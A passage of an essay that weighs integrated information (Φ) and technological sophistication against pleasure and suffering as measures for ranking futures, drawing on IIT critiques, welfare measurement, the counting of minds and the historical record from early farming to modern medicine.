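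But under the theory, a civilisation would probably divide into many separate systems rather than form a single one. *System Integrated Information* (2022) describes how a large set of units "condenses" into complexes that do not overlap. Cutting weak links destroys little, and the links between people are much weaker than those within a brain, so a city would probably contain many separate complexes, including one for each conscious person.

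Everything else in the city would belong to some complex too. According to *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), the theory implies that complexes fill all of space, most of them so slight that Tononi calls them "ontological dust". Scoring the city would mean choosing whether to add up the values of Φ, average them or take the highest, and whether to count the dust. Adding up pleasure involves similar choices.

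Using the exclusion postulate to divide systems into subjects would not favour Φ over pleasure either. If the postulate could settle whether two identical uploaded minds were one subject or two, people who care about pleasure could use the answer too.

The rule's neutrality is also doubtful. Albantakis and colleagues justify it by the principle that "what exists is what exists the most", which is a substantial metaphysical claim. Another theory might allow overlapping systems to be conscious at once, or might choose between them by Φ instead of φₛ. Barrett and colleagues consider exclusion a reasonable assumption, but say it is arguably the theory's only axiom that is not obvious from introspection.

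The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch objects that the exclusion axiom makes a system's consciousness depend on what surrounds it, which seems to conflict with another axiom, that experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that this other axiom requires only that consciousness not depend on an outside observer's point of view.

The rule can have odd consequences. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* describes a hypothetical workshop where people communicate so intensely that the group becomes more integrated than its members. The group would then be conscious, and its members would no longer be. They might go on talking and working as before, but anyone using the theory to score the future would have to count one subject instead of dozens. The rule becomes a value judgement when people use it to decide whose experiences matter, even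 if it didn't begin as one.

### Where the definition breaks down

Exact computation soon becomes impractical as the number of units grows. Twenty units can be divided into parts in about 52 trillion ways, even ignoring the direction of each cut, and the search for a complex must cover about a million subsets of the twenty. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026) puts the limit of exact calculation at roughly a dozen units.

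The theory also doesn't fix the units or time steps in advance. In a brain, the units might be neurons, molecules or whole regions, and each step might last a millisecond or a minute. The right combination, or "grain", is the one that gives the highest integrated information, so a full calculation would have to compare every possible grain. Barrett and Mediano say that no convincing shortcut exists.

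Barrett and Mediano argue that version 3.0 of integrated information theory does not give Φ an exact definition for physical systems in general. This is a separate problem from being hard to compute, since Kolmogorov complexity is hard to compute but still has an exact definition.

Part of their case concerns the choice of distance. Suppose two states of a system differ by 3 on one unit and by 4 on another. The distance between them is 7 if we add the differences, 5 if we measure in a straight line, and 4 if we take only the larger difference. The theory gave no reason to prefer any of these, and the choice can greatly change how the measure behaves. Albantakis and colleagues mostly answer this objection in version 4.0 by using a measure of information that they say is the only one to meet their requirements. But Mayeux notes that several possible causes or effects of a group of units can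 still tie for first place, and the value of Φ can depend on which one we choose.

The calculation also requires a finite list of possible states, or at least precise limits on their range, because it treats all of them as equally likely. But the voltage across a neuron's membrane has no precise upper limit. Dividing the voltages into bands would give a finite list, but somebody would have to show that Φ does not keep growing as the bands get narrower.

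The most serious problem is that the formula requires the present state alone to determine the probabilities of the next one. Barrett and Mediano give the example of a quantity that moves up or down by one at random at each step, described only by whether it is above a certain line. If it is just above the line, it has an even chance of being above it at the next step, and if it is higher, it is certain to be. The present state doesn't tell us which case applies, though earlier states might. We also can't treat all heights as equally likely, because there is no limit to them.

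One such description is enough to leave Φ undefined, since the theory takes a maximum over every possible grain. Brains have memory in this sense at many levels, from individual ion channels to the electrical rhythms measured at the scalp, and a civilisation would surely have it too.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the problem remains in version 4.0 of the theory, which gives no value for a brain, and that nobody has calculated Φ for any realistic model of a physical system. They suspect that the only solution may be to rewrite the theory to use only the present state, but this would play down its central causal mechanisms. For now, Φ is a worse candidate than Kolmogorov complexity, and davidad's claim that integrated information is less vague than pleasure holds only for toy systems.

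### What experiments have tested

Brain researchers use measurable substitutes for Φ. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI. Researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and it helps doctors assess patients with brain injuries.

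Barrett and colleagues call PCI a proxy for Φ rather than an approximation, because an approximation has a known limit on its error. They compare it to using gross domestic product as a proxy for a country's standard of living. Other proxies for Φ have often moved in opposite directions when researchers made the same change to a simple simulated system. If davidad's supporters used one of these measures, they would be using a proxy for Φ, which was itself meant as a proxy for technological progress. PCI also depends on a magnetic pulse, which has no equivalent for a civilisation.

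The larger tests of the theory have not measured Φ either. The Cogitate Consortium tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory, which explains consciousness as the sharing of information across the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand, and the results, published in *Nature* in 2025, went against some predictions of each. As Barrett and colleagues point out, IIT's predictions concerned where in the brain consciousness arises and which patterns of connectivity go with it, and none involved a measure of integrated information.

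Another collaboration, INTREPID, aims to test a more distinctive prediction of IIT, that disabling a silent neuron should change the experience. Under IIT, a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it could have fired. Confirming the prediction would support a core claim of the theory, but it would not make Φ well defined.

Critics have also questioned whether the theory is scientific. In September 2023 a large group of researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. SelfAwarePatterns' blog post about that week's events, *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023), begins with the neuroscientist Steve Fleming's concerns about how the media had presented the early Cogitate results. The dispute continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, with a critique published under the name IIT-Concerned, a reply from Tononi and colleagues, and a commentary by Alex Gomez-Marin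 and Anil Seth that sought to move beyond the accusation. One complaint is that IIT implies there is some consciousness almost everywhere. Barrett and colleagues, who include Seth, reply that nearly every account of consciousness looks implausible on close inspection.

Integrated information theory (IIT) has a strong version, which identifies consciousness with the theory's quantities in every physical system, and a weak version, which looks for correlations in particular experimental settings. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) results fit the weak version as well as the strong one, and arguably fit global workspace theory too. Scoring a civilisation would require something like the strong version, because we can't infer anything about cities or machines from a correlation found in human brains.

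### Grids that outscore brains

Even where Φ is well defined, it can be enormous for systems that nobody would call advanced. Aaronson objected in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (2014) that some very simple circuits would have more Φ than a human brain. His examples included expanders, which are sparse networks where any cut into two large parts severs many connections, and an enlarged version of the circuit that decodes Reed-Solomon codes, which CD players use to correct errors from scratches. According to integrated information theory, a large enough circuit of this kind would be more conscious than a person.

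Tononi answered with a 14-page essay, advising Aaronson in its title to "stare at a blank wall and reconsider". As Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Tononi accepted the consequence that large, simple networks of this kind are conscious. Tononi and Andrew Haun later argued that a grid of connected units would experience empty space, because the overlaps between groups of neighbouring units match the overlaps between regions of the visual field. On this view, we experience more than we tend to notice when we look at a blank wall.

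Aaronson replied, in *Integrated Information Theory: Virgil Griffith opines*, that Tononi was using intuition selectively. Tononi cited the cerebellum's low Φ as support for the theory because the cerebellum seems not to be conscious, but he dismissed the equally strong intuition that a grid is not conscious. Under the theory, a simple grid with ten times the Φ of your brain would have ten times the "amount" of consciousness, and the philosopher Adam Pautz (2015), in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, asked what that could mean. In a comment that the science writer John Horgan published in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, Pautz considered whether "amount" could refer to the number of experiences, their intensity or the information in them, and rejected all three.

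Mayeux's October 2026 preprint makes the problem more precise by using version 4.0 of the theory and proving that his system is a complex. Tononi had noted that Aaronson's calculations used an older version, and other large values of Φ came from systems that nobody had shown to be complexes. Mayeux checked his proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

The system is a ring of N units. At each step, a unit turns on if an odd number of three units are on, namely itself and its two clockwise neighbours. If all the units start on, each of them stays on, so the ring never changes. For rings of at least eight units, where N is not a multiple of three, Mayeux proves that in this state

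Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where ⌊N²/8⌋ is N²/8 rounded down. With 20 units, Φ is at least 26 million. With 40 units, it is at least 1.8 × 10⁴⁶.

These numbers are so large because of relations. Every run of three or more neighbouring units is a distinction, and any set of runs that share a unit forms a relation. In the 20-unit ring, Mayeux identifies 81 runs that pass through one unit, and there are about 2 × 10²⁴ ways to choose a set from them. Each relation contributes very little, but there are so many that their total is large.

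A short program could describe the whole ring, so its algorithmic sophistication is tiny. davidad's two proxies therefore give almost opposite results for it.

Barrett and colleagues think that IIT can survive such examples. They propose to describe consciousness by several quantities, such as average Φ, how much the cause-effect structure changes over time, and how complex that structure is. An inactive grid would have a high average Φ, but its structure would never change and would have very low complexity. Its experience would be an empty space in which nothing happens. This result is more plausible, but the proposal no longer uses Φ as an overall score, and they accept that the grids challenge "the utility of Φ itself".

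davidad, who was not sure that integrated information should be called consciousness, could have denied that the ring is conscious and valued its integrated information anyway. But a ring of 40 logic gates that never changes is not advanced technology either. Pruss (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory doesn't seem to get integrated information right*, also doubts that Φ succeeds as a measure of integration, whether or not integration has anything to do with consciousness.

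### Computers with little Φ

Conventional computers have the opposite problem, because they can perform complex tasks and may still have low Φ. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, Tononi and Koch (2014) argue that simulating a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses would not make a computer conscious, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around the machine. IIT applies to the physical hardware, which they suspect would break down into many tiny complexes with low Φ because each component in a digital circuit connects directly to only a few others.

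That explanation is incomplete, since each unit in Mayeux's ring depends on only three units, including itself. The pattern of connections must matter as well as their number. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates this with two networks from the work on version 4.0. The mostly feed-forward one has a Φ below 1 ibit, while the other, a lattice with many feedback loops, has a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

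Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through small examples in which a simple stored-program computer simulates another system exactly. Although the two do the same things, IIT does not assign them the same experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* adds that Φ stays low at every level of description, including the software level, because anything the software does still depends on the processor.

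This is a serious defect in a measure of technology. A data centre's Φ would barely change if its software went from sorting photographs to designing vaccines. If a civilisation moved most of its thinking from brains to conventional computers, its technology might advance greatly while its total Φ fell sharply. The same would happen if minds were uploaded to such machines. On Tononi's theory, even a perfect version of davidad's uploaded worm would probably have much less Φ than the worm itself.

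Φ depends on how a machine is wired rather than on what it can do, so engineers could raise it by building hardware with more physical feedback, without giving the machines any new abilities.

### More consciousness, pleasant or not

Even if all these problems were solved and Φ did measure the amount of consciousness, it would not show whether that consciousness was pleasant. A person in agony and a person in bliss could have the same Φ. On a suffering-focused view, a future with more Φ might be much worse than one with less.

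Albantakis and colleagues mention mood and feeling only in a list of features an experience can lack. In principle, the theory's cause-effect structure could include them, since it is supposed to account for everything about how an experience feels. So far, the theory's supporters have used this structure to explain the experience of space and the sense that time flows. Barrett and colleagues say the theory has not yet addressed the capacity for suffering, and doubt it could capture every important aspect of consciousness.

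If somebody found the structure that corresponds to pain, the theory would define suffering about as exactly as it defines Φ. Wei Dai could then answer davidad's challenge using the theory that davidad recommended.

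## Are pleasure and suffering harder to define, and does it matter?

Nobody has yet found a physical structure that corresponds to pain, so davidad's challenge to define pleasure and suffering still needs an answer. The challenge is more serious than his few lines in the thread suggest. Mathematicians share a definition of Kolmogorov complexity, but two people who agree that a holiday was pleasant may disagree about what its pleasantness consisted of. Even if they settled that, they would have no unit for comparing how much they enjoyed it. If they had a unit, they still couldn't tell how much pleasure a whole future contains without knowing how many subjects there were to feel it. These problems get worse as minds become less like ours, and the long-run future may contain some that are very different.

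### What pleasure is

Most philosophical accounts of pleasure are of two kinds. On a felt-quality account, experiences are pleasant because of a feeling they all share. On an attitude account, they are pleasant because of how the person having them responds to them, so a bath is pleasant if the person in it likes the experience for its own sake, whatever it feels like.

The usual objection to the felt-quality account is that pleasures have no common feel. Taking a hot bath and solving the last clue of a crossword can both be pleasant, but it is hard to find a sensation they share. If they share none, pleasure can't be defined by a common feel.

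In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, Rawlette uses evidence from neuroscience and psychology to defend the view that pleasure and suffering have a felt quality. Grief and loneliness involve some of the same neural pathways that make physical pain unpleasant, and the opiate drugs that relieve pain also reduce signs of distress in animals separated from their companions. She also cites experiments by Michel Cabanac and others in which people rated very different pleasures and displeasures on a single scale, then tended to make choices that gave them the highest total. For example, someone who rated a cold room at −4 and a game at +6 would be expected to put up with the cold to play.

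This evidence does not show that there is a common feel. The same pathway could cause quite different feelings, and people could use a single scale to rate how much they like things, as the attitude account predicts. A comparison with loudness may better defend the idea of a common feel. A flute and a drill sound nothing alike, yet each is loud to some degree, and nobody expects to hear loudness on its own. All experiences could likewise vary in pleasantness without having a separate sensation in common.

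The attitude account has its own difficulty. It implies that a toothache is bad because people want it to stop, whereas most people would say they want it to stop because it feels bad. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard supports the attitude account's explanation by pointing out that lying down or taking a tranquilliser makes pain less horrible without, in her view, changing the sensations.

Rawlette agrees that pain has at least two parts. Some patients on morphine, or with certain kinds of brain damage, still have the sensation but no longer find it bad. She thinks they have lost a feeling of badness, and that this feeling cannot be defined as a disposition to avoid the sensation. People sometimes pull away from harm by reflex without feeling pain, and newborn babies seem to feel pain although they cannot plan to avoid it.

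Rawlette cites the work of Paul Brand, who treated people whose leprosy had left them unable to feel pain in their hands and feet. He made gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned the wearers when they were injuring themselves, but they carried on anyway. He then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and they switched it off. She concludes that the brain needs a warning that is both felt and motivating, and that pain is such a warning because it is intrinsically bad.

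These cases are evidence against equating the badness of pain with avoidance behaviour or planning. They are weaker evidence against an attitude account that requires only a simple dislike of the sensation, which a newborn could have. That account also fits Brand's results, since the warnings made no difference until the wearers minded them. Some philosophers combine the two approaches and say that an experience is pleasant if the way it feels disposes us to want it.

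The disagreement matters less for ranking futures than one might expect. On all of these accounts, a toothache is bad and a patient is better off on morphine. The accounts could disagree about very simple animals or machines, if some have feelings but nothing that amounts to liking or disliking them. That would make a future with trillions of such beings hard to judge, though a future full of people in agony would still be bad on every account.

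### Measuring how people feel

Researchers can ask people how they feel at that moment, for example by prompting them on their phones at random times of day. With enough answers, they can estimate how much of someone's week was pleasant. This method comes closest to measuring pleasure and suffering, but it works only for people who can describe their feelings, and answering a prompt interrupts the experience.

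Large surveys more often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The answer is a judgement about a life, and it can include things people value besides how they feel. A nurse who finds most of her shifts exhausting might give a high score because she is proud of her work.

Memory can also distort how people rate past experiences. People tend to judge a painful episode by its worst moment and its end, and to give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose one dental procedure causes ten minutes of pain at level 6, and another causes the same ten minutes followed by five more at level 2. Multiplying pain level by minutes gives a total of 60 for the first and 70 for the second. But patients may remember the second as less bad because it ended more gently.

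Choices are another kind of evidence, because people and animals will spend money, make an effort or give up comfort to get some experiences and avoid others. A hen that pushes through a heavy door to reach a patch of dust shows how much she wants a dust bath. But wanting something is different from enjoying it. An addict may try very hard to get a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

A measure of pleasure based on brain activity carries over any mistakes in the reports that researchers used to calibrate it. The philosopher David Pearce accepts on his website, HedWeb, that introspection is unreliable, and that people who sincerely describe their own motives sometimes make them up, but he argues that biology cannot do without it. Scientists can put an electrode in a so-called pleasure centre and show that an animal will do almost anything to have it switched on, but they need somebody's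 report to connect that brain state with felt pleasure. Pearce himself identified pleasure closely with the brain's dopamine system, which many neuroscientists now associate more with wanting than with enjoyment.

All four methods work better for comparisons within one life than between lives. Ana and Ben may both rate an injection at 7 out of 10 but feel different amounts of pain, because Ana reserves 10 for childbirth and Ben, who has never been badly hurt, reserves it for a broken finger. We usually assume that people with similar bodies and brains feel similar things in similar situations. This assumption rests on the principle that nature is uniform, which HedWeb calls unverifiable but indispensable. The assumption is reasonable for Ana and Ben, but it helps much less with an octopus or an uploaded mind.

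Part of the difficulty is how to measure the duration of pleasure and suffering. Mogensen points out in *Welfare and felt duration* that small animals with a fast metabolism and digital minds might experience far more time than we do in the same minute. If an uploaded mind ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain, and its experience sped up to match, a one-minute headache would feel nearly 17 hours long. That headache would count a thousand times as much as a human's one-minute headache if we should measure pain by felt duration, but only equally if we should measure it by the clock. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats this as an open question, along with whether there are degrees of consciousness that affect how much a pain matters.

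The same agenda includes the question of where the zero level of welfare lies, below which a life is bad for the person living it. Suppose a thousand people all score 4 on a ten-point scale. If the zero level is 3, each is one point above it and together they add 1,000 points to total welfare. If it is 5, they subtract 1,000.

Some comparisons avoid these problems. If two futures are the same except that some people in one of them no longer have headaches, that future contains less suffering wherever the zero level lies and however Ana compares with Ben. But most futures that people want to compare differ in many more ways, including who exists.

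### How many minds?

For humans and other animals today, the division into subjects that davidad objected to is rarely a problem in practice, because we can count one subject for each brain. There are a few hard cases, such as Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head whose brains seem to share some sensory information. Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, once tried to scrape it off her own tongue while only Krista was eating it. If the twins literally shared a pain, we wouldn't know whether to count it once or twice.

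In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same state. Digital minds would make such cases common, since anyone with a spare computer could copy them. Under the view he calls Duplication there are two experiences, and under the view he calls Unification there is only one. He separates this from the question of how many persons there are, because one person might have two identical experiences at once, or two persons might share a single experience.

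He defends Duplication mainly by pointing to the consequences of Unification. If somebody copied a brain in severe pain, Unification implies that the copy would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason not to make it. In an infinite universe, every possible state of a human brain would almost certainly exist somewhere whatever we do, so under Unification nobody could ever cause or prevent any pain. Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some astronomers will by chance misread the temperature of space. We trust our own reading because accurate readings are far more common than mistaken ones, but they would not be far more common if identical experiences counted only once.

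The only explicit opponent Bostrom found was Arnold Zuboff, who held that there is only one person in all conscious life. Zuboff imagined surgeons swapping matching pieces of two identical brains at opposite ends of a table until each brain lay where the other had been. If you were one of these brains, he argued, you would end up at the other end without having moved, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two identical streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we call yours.

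Duplication settles the case of two separate copies, but Bostrom shows that it leads to stranger cases. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines splitting such a computer in two by first dividing each wire lengthwise with a thin sheet of insulation and then moving the halves apart. The second mind must appear when the insulation goes in, because each half can then compute independently. Before that, current could flow around a blockage in one half by passing through the other.

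He then imagines insulation that sometimes lets a signal through, or a computer with unreliable parts that, on one lucky run, all do what reliable parts would have done. If the parts are only slightly unreliable, the program surely runs and the experience occurs, but if their outputs are completely random, no program has run. He finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact point between these extremes. He suggests that the amount of experience falls gradually, so that a system could produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. The pain would feel the same, but there would be less of it, in the sense that there is less pain when one person is in pain than when two are.

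The alternative, he says, is that in such cases there is no definite answer about whether the program has run. Counting fractions of a mind could then make a vague concept more precise. Either way, we can no longer count pain in whole numbers of subjects, but smoothly varying amounts of pain are in principle no harder to add up.

Minds that contain other minds are harder to count. Brian Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, discusses a thought experiment in which the people of China use telephones to carry out the same operations as the cells of a brain. If a mind depends only on such operations, China as a whole would be conscious, and so would each citizen. We could count every citizen and add one for the country. But China without one citizen who plays a minor role would carry out nearly the same operations, and it is unclear whether to count that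 group as another mind.

Tomasik considers several rules for counting minds. Counting only the smallest would exclude the mind of China, although its experiences differ from those of any citizen. Counting only the largest would leave out the citizens, who are still conscious while they make their telephone calls. Counting every possible collection of parts gives absurd numbers. Three parts form seven collections, and the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe form about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰. Many of these collections would be nearly identical, such as your body and your body plus a little air.

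He thinks it is more promising to choose a type of experience, such as a particular kind of fear, and count the smallest systems organised in the way that produces it. That could leave out kinds of suffering that nobody thought to list. For now, he picks the most obvious minds at each level, weights them by how sentient they seem, and adds them up, which he admits is makeshift. He would distrust a theory so abstract that it obscured how terrible ordinary animal suffering is.

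### Totals and averages

Once we have decided which subjects to count, we must decide how to combine their welfare. The two simplest methods are to add it up or to take the average. Suppose that three populations have the following levels of welfare, where zero is neutral:

| Population | Welfare of its members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 8 | 80 | 8 |
| B | 30 people at 4 | 120 | 4 |
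| C | 29 people at 5, one at −25 | 120 | 4 |

B has more total welfare than A but lower average welfare. B and C are equal on both measures, but on a suffering-focused view B is clearly better because nobody in it suffers.

Deciding whom to count can reverse the ranking. Suppose population B is ten uploaded people, each running as three identical copies. Under Duplication, B's total is still 120. Under Unification, B has only ten streams of experience at 4, so its total falls to 40, and A is now better on both methods. davidad was right that a sum of pleasure depends on deciding whom to count.

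### The same choice for complexity

davidad thought that his own proxies avoided such decisions, but Φ needs its exclusion rule. For complexity, the best evidence comes from people who want to use it as the basis of ethics. Vidal and Delahaye, who would measure value by logical depth, list five ways of combining the depth of different things. They call these the global, additive, egalitarian, elitist and Nashian conceptions. The last is named after the mathematician John Nash and multiplies the depths together.

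Suppose that future A has two identical libraries, and that a computer would need 100 hours to produce the contents of either from its shortest description. Future B has two libraries with nothing in common, one needing 130 hours and the other 50. The five rules then give these scores:

| Rule | What it measures | Future A | Future B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Depth of everything taken together | About 100 | About 180 | B |
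| Additive | Sum of the separate depths | 200 | 180 | A |
| Egalitarian | Depth of the shallowest part | 100 | 50 | A |
| Elitist | Depth of the deepest part | 100 | 130 | B |
| Nashian | Product of the depths | 10,000 | 6,500 | A |

The global score for A is only about 100 because a computer that has produced one library can copy it almost immediately. The additive rule counts the same work twice.

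Every rule except the global one requires us to divide the world into parts, and the result depends on how we do it. If the two libraries in each future belong to one library service, and we treat the service as a single part, A scores about 100 and B about 180 under all five rules. B now wins under every rule, even though the books in each library are the same as before. Choosing how to divide the world is the same kind of decision that davidad objected to in the case of pleasure.

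Vidal and Delahaye say there are arguments for each rule and do not choose between them. They add that any measure of value, including human happiness, faces the same choice, so the problem is not a special weakness of their proposal. This is a fair defence of complexity as a basis for ethics, but if they are right, complexity lacks the advantage over pleasure that davidad claimed.

He could reply that he meant the global rule, which does avoid the division, but under that rule copies count for almost nothing. Vidal and Delahaye accept this for books, where destroying one of a hundred copies is less serious than destroying the last, though they note that copies can be useful as backups and for giving people access. It is harder to accept for minds. A world with a million identical copies of an uploaded person would score about the same as a world with one, and deleting all but one of the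 copies would barely lower the score. Choosing the global rule therefore implicitly settles the question about duplicates, since it treats copies of a mind much as Unification does. Scoring the universe as a whole also brings back the very low ceiling on algorithmic sophistication.

Measuring even a single object requires choosing when its history begins. Vidal and Delahaye ask whether the history that gives a human being their depth begins at their own birth, their parents' births, or the origin of life. They also admit that a strict use of their measure would value a genius above an average person. They prefer equal rights for everyone, but for reasons that don't come from logical depth: the alternative would cause serious social and political difficulties and seems less compatible with democracy.

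### From better defined to better to pursue

Suppose someone fixed these problems and defined technological sophistication exactly, while pleasure stayed vague. Wei Dai argued, in reply to davidad, that this would not make technology the better goal. He gave the example of someone who wants to maximise the smoothness of the universe because smoothness is even easier to define than technology. A universe of evenly spread gas would meet that goal very well, but hardly anyone would want it.

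The example shows that being easy to define is not enough to make something worth pursuing. The argument might still work if a clear definition were necessary and something else favoured technology over smoothness. But people pursue many things they cannot define. Doctors disagree about what health is and whether some conditions are illnesses, but this is no reason for them to promote height instead because it is easier to measure. A vague concept can also have clear cases, and a person screaming with kidney stones is a clear case of suffering.

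A more radical sceptic could say that "suffering" does not refer to anything definite enough to matter. That would be a reason to stop ranking futures by suffering, but the sceptic would still need to explain what is good about technology to justify ranking them by that instead.

Wei Dai also argued that people may later be able to define things that nobody can define now. He thought that if he were much smarter and had a few decades to work on the problem, he could probably define suffering and work out how to reach a future with less of it and the same technology. He asked whether davidad would give him that chance. To refuse, davidad would have to be confident that suffering was impossible to define, or that nobody could reduce it much without giving up technology. He would need the same confidence about every other value Wei Dai might name.

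People could tell hot from cold long before anyone could define temperature, and it would have been foolish to gauge the warmth of a house by the brightness of its fire just because brightness was easier to judge. But temperature turned out to be a single quantity that different thermometers could measure consistently. Pleasure may turn out to be several things that usually occur together, in which case a better science of the mind would replace the question of what pleasure is with separate questions about each of them.

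XiXiDu raised a different doubt in the thread. A chimpanzee made as clever as a human and asked to reduce the suffering of chimpanzees might propose democracy, health insurance and supermarkets, which other chimpanzees would not appreciate. Similarly, a much cleverer Wei Dai might define suffering in a way that the present Wei Dai would not recognise. Wei Dai replied that he was only trying to introduce some doubt, not claiming a conclusive case. Some doubt is enough to support his argument for keeping the option open, because committing the future to technology now may remove the chance to use a better definition of suffering later.

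The best case for davidad's side is the practical one that a cruder target everyone can check might do more good than a better one nobody can enforce. If people must act on a goal together, or somebody must audit it, they need a usable way to measure it. If a government promises to improve people's lives and nobody has said how to measure the improvement, its officials can claim success whatever happens. The danger is greater over centuries, because later generations may reinterpret a vague promise to suit themselves.

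This is a good reason to use proxies, but it does not show that the proxy is what matters. Auditors, for example, check a charity's accounts because they care what happens to the money. The same reason also favours measures that people can apply, which rules out algorithmic sophistication and Φ. An auditor could use a civilisation's energy consumption, but could also count how many people had surgery without an anaesthetic last year, or ask a random sample of people how much pain they are in. Such figures leave out a great deal, including most animals, and they depend on all the assumptions about Ana and Ben. But they are easier to collect than any of the measures davidad proposed, and are much more clearly connected with how well people's lives are going.

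## Has better technology meant better lives so far?

davidad called technological progress a fairly good indicator of lack of suffering over the long term. Historians can check this by counting the plainest forms of suffering, most of which have become much rarer in the past two hundred years.

### Death, disease and pain

Through most of history, nearly half of all children died before they grew up. The share seems to have been about as high among the farmers of ancient and medieval states as among hunter-gatherers, so thousands of years of ploughs, ships and metalwork made little difference to it. Now fewer than 5 in 100 children die before the age of 15. Most of the decline came from clean water, vaccines, antibiotics and better food, all of which depend on technology.

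Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it and left many survivors scarred or blind. It killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out, and nobody has caught it naturally since 1977.

Western surgeons had no reliable way to make a patient unconscious until 1846, when a dentist demonstrated ether in Boston. The novelist Fanny Burney, who had a breast removed in 1811, wrote that she screamed the whole time the surgeon was cutting. Surgeons now carry out more than 300 million operations a year, most of them with an anaesthetic.

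Famine has declined less smoothly. It killed more than ten million people in several of the decades between the 1870s and the 1960s, and probably fewer than a million in the 2010s, when the world had far more people to feed. But the deadliest famine on record came late in this period, in China between 1959 and 1961. The government's farm policies led to tens of millions of deaths, even though the country already had railways and telephones.

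These figures are the best evidence for davidad's claim. Many of them count deaths, though, and preventing a death doesn't always reduce suffering, since someone who survives childhood may later spend years with arthritis or dementia. Anaesthesia is better evidence of reduced suffering than life expectancy is, because it removes pain directly.

Pain relief also shows that better lives depend on more than technology. Morphine is cheap, and chemists have known how to make it for two centuries. Yet the poorest half of the world's people live in countries that receive only about 1% of the opioid painkillers distributed each year. Strict drug laws, fear of addiction and a shortage of trained staff keep morphine from many people who are dying of cancer.

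### Foragers and farmers

Wei Dai's counterexample was the much earlier change from hunting and gathering to farming. Farming eventually made cities, writing and metallurgy possible, but many early farmers seem to have been less healthy than the foragers before them. If technology indicates welfare, those farmers should have been better off.

Adult height depends partly on how well a child eats and how often the child is ill. In a series of skeletons from the eastern Mediterranean, men averaged about 177 cm before farming and about 161 cm by the late Neolithic, several thousand years after farming began. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people turned from foraging to maize about a thousand years ago. Archaeologists there found that tooth defects that form when hunger or illness interrupts a child's growth became about 50% more common, signs of anaemia about four times as common, and signs of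 infection about three times as common. A diet based on a few starchy crops would explain some of this, and crowded villages, where infections spread easily, would explain more.

Critics of this evidence point out that the skeletons in a cemetery are a poor sample of the people who were alive. Bone takes time to react to disease, so a child who dies quickly of an infection leaves a skeleton with no sign of it, while a stronger child who survives carries the marks for life. More marks could therefore mean that more people were surviving, a problem called the osteological paradox. Farming communities also had more babies, so babies made up more of their dead, which lowers the average age at death even if nobody's chances of survival have changed.

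The heights are also uncertain because the early samples are small and because Europe's first farmers were largely descended from Anatolian migrants, who may have been shorter for genetic reasons. Researchers have since compared ancient DNA with bone measurements and found that early European farmers were still roughly four centimetres shorter than expected from their genes.

On balance, early farmers were probably less healthy than foragers in many places. This doesn't establish that they felt worse, because a skeleton can bear traces of years spent grinding grain but not of grief, boredom or the relief of having a full granary in winter.

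Wei Dai added that a universe without life or technology would contain even less suffering than either way of living. This counts against davidad's claim if "lack of suffering" refers to a total, because the Earth's total was zero before there were animals and has been higher ever since, including throughout the history of technology. The claim is more plausible if it concerns how much a typical individual suffers, or the balance of happiness over suffering.

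### Better tools, more people

In 1798, the economist Thomas Malthus offered an explanation for why better techniques might leave people no better off. When people have more food, more of their children survive, and the larger population eats the surplus.

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, put this argument into a simple model. Each worker's income depends on how much land there is per worker and how well people can use it:

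income per worker = (A × X / L)^α

Here A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land, L is the number of workers, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker lowers the income of the others. Parents spend a fixed share of their income, γ, on raising children, and each surviving child costs ρ, so each parent has γ × income / ρ surviving children.

For simplicity, each child in the model has only one parent, so the population stays constant when each parent has one surviving child. This happens when income equals ρ/γ. That expression does not include technology, so technology has no effect on income in the long run.

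Suppose that α is ½ and that a better plough doubles A. Income per person immediately rises by 41%, and each parent raises 1.41 children on average. The next generation has 41% more workers on the same land, so its income is only 19% above the original level. A generation later, income is 9% above it. Eventually income returns to its original level, with twice as many people.

The Black Death left survivors with more land each, so their incomes rose until the population recovered. One of the worst episodes of suffering in European history thus raised income per person, which is a good reason not to treat income as a measure of suffering.

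Ashraf and Galor tested the model on data for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Their main measure of technology was the number of years since most people in a country's present-day territory took up farming. Places that started early tended to have more advanced techniques later, because farms can feed people who do not produce food, such as scribes and smiths. As a check, they also built a direct index of technological sophistication from an archaeological atlas, which grades each culture on a three-point scale in communications, industry, transport and agriculture. In industry, for example, a culture with neither pottery nor metalwork gets the lowest grade, and one with both gets the highest.

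The table shows the change associated with a 1% higher value of each measure, after adjusting for land quality, latitude, access to water and continent.

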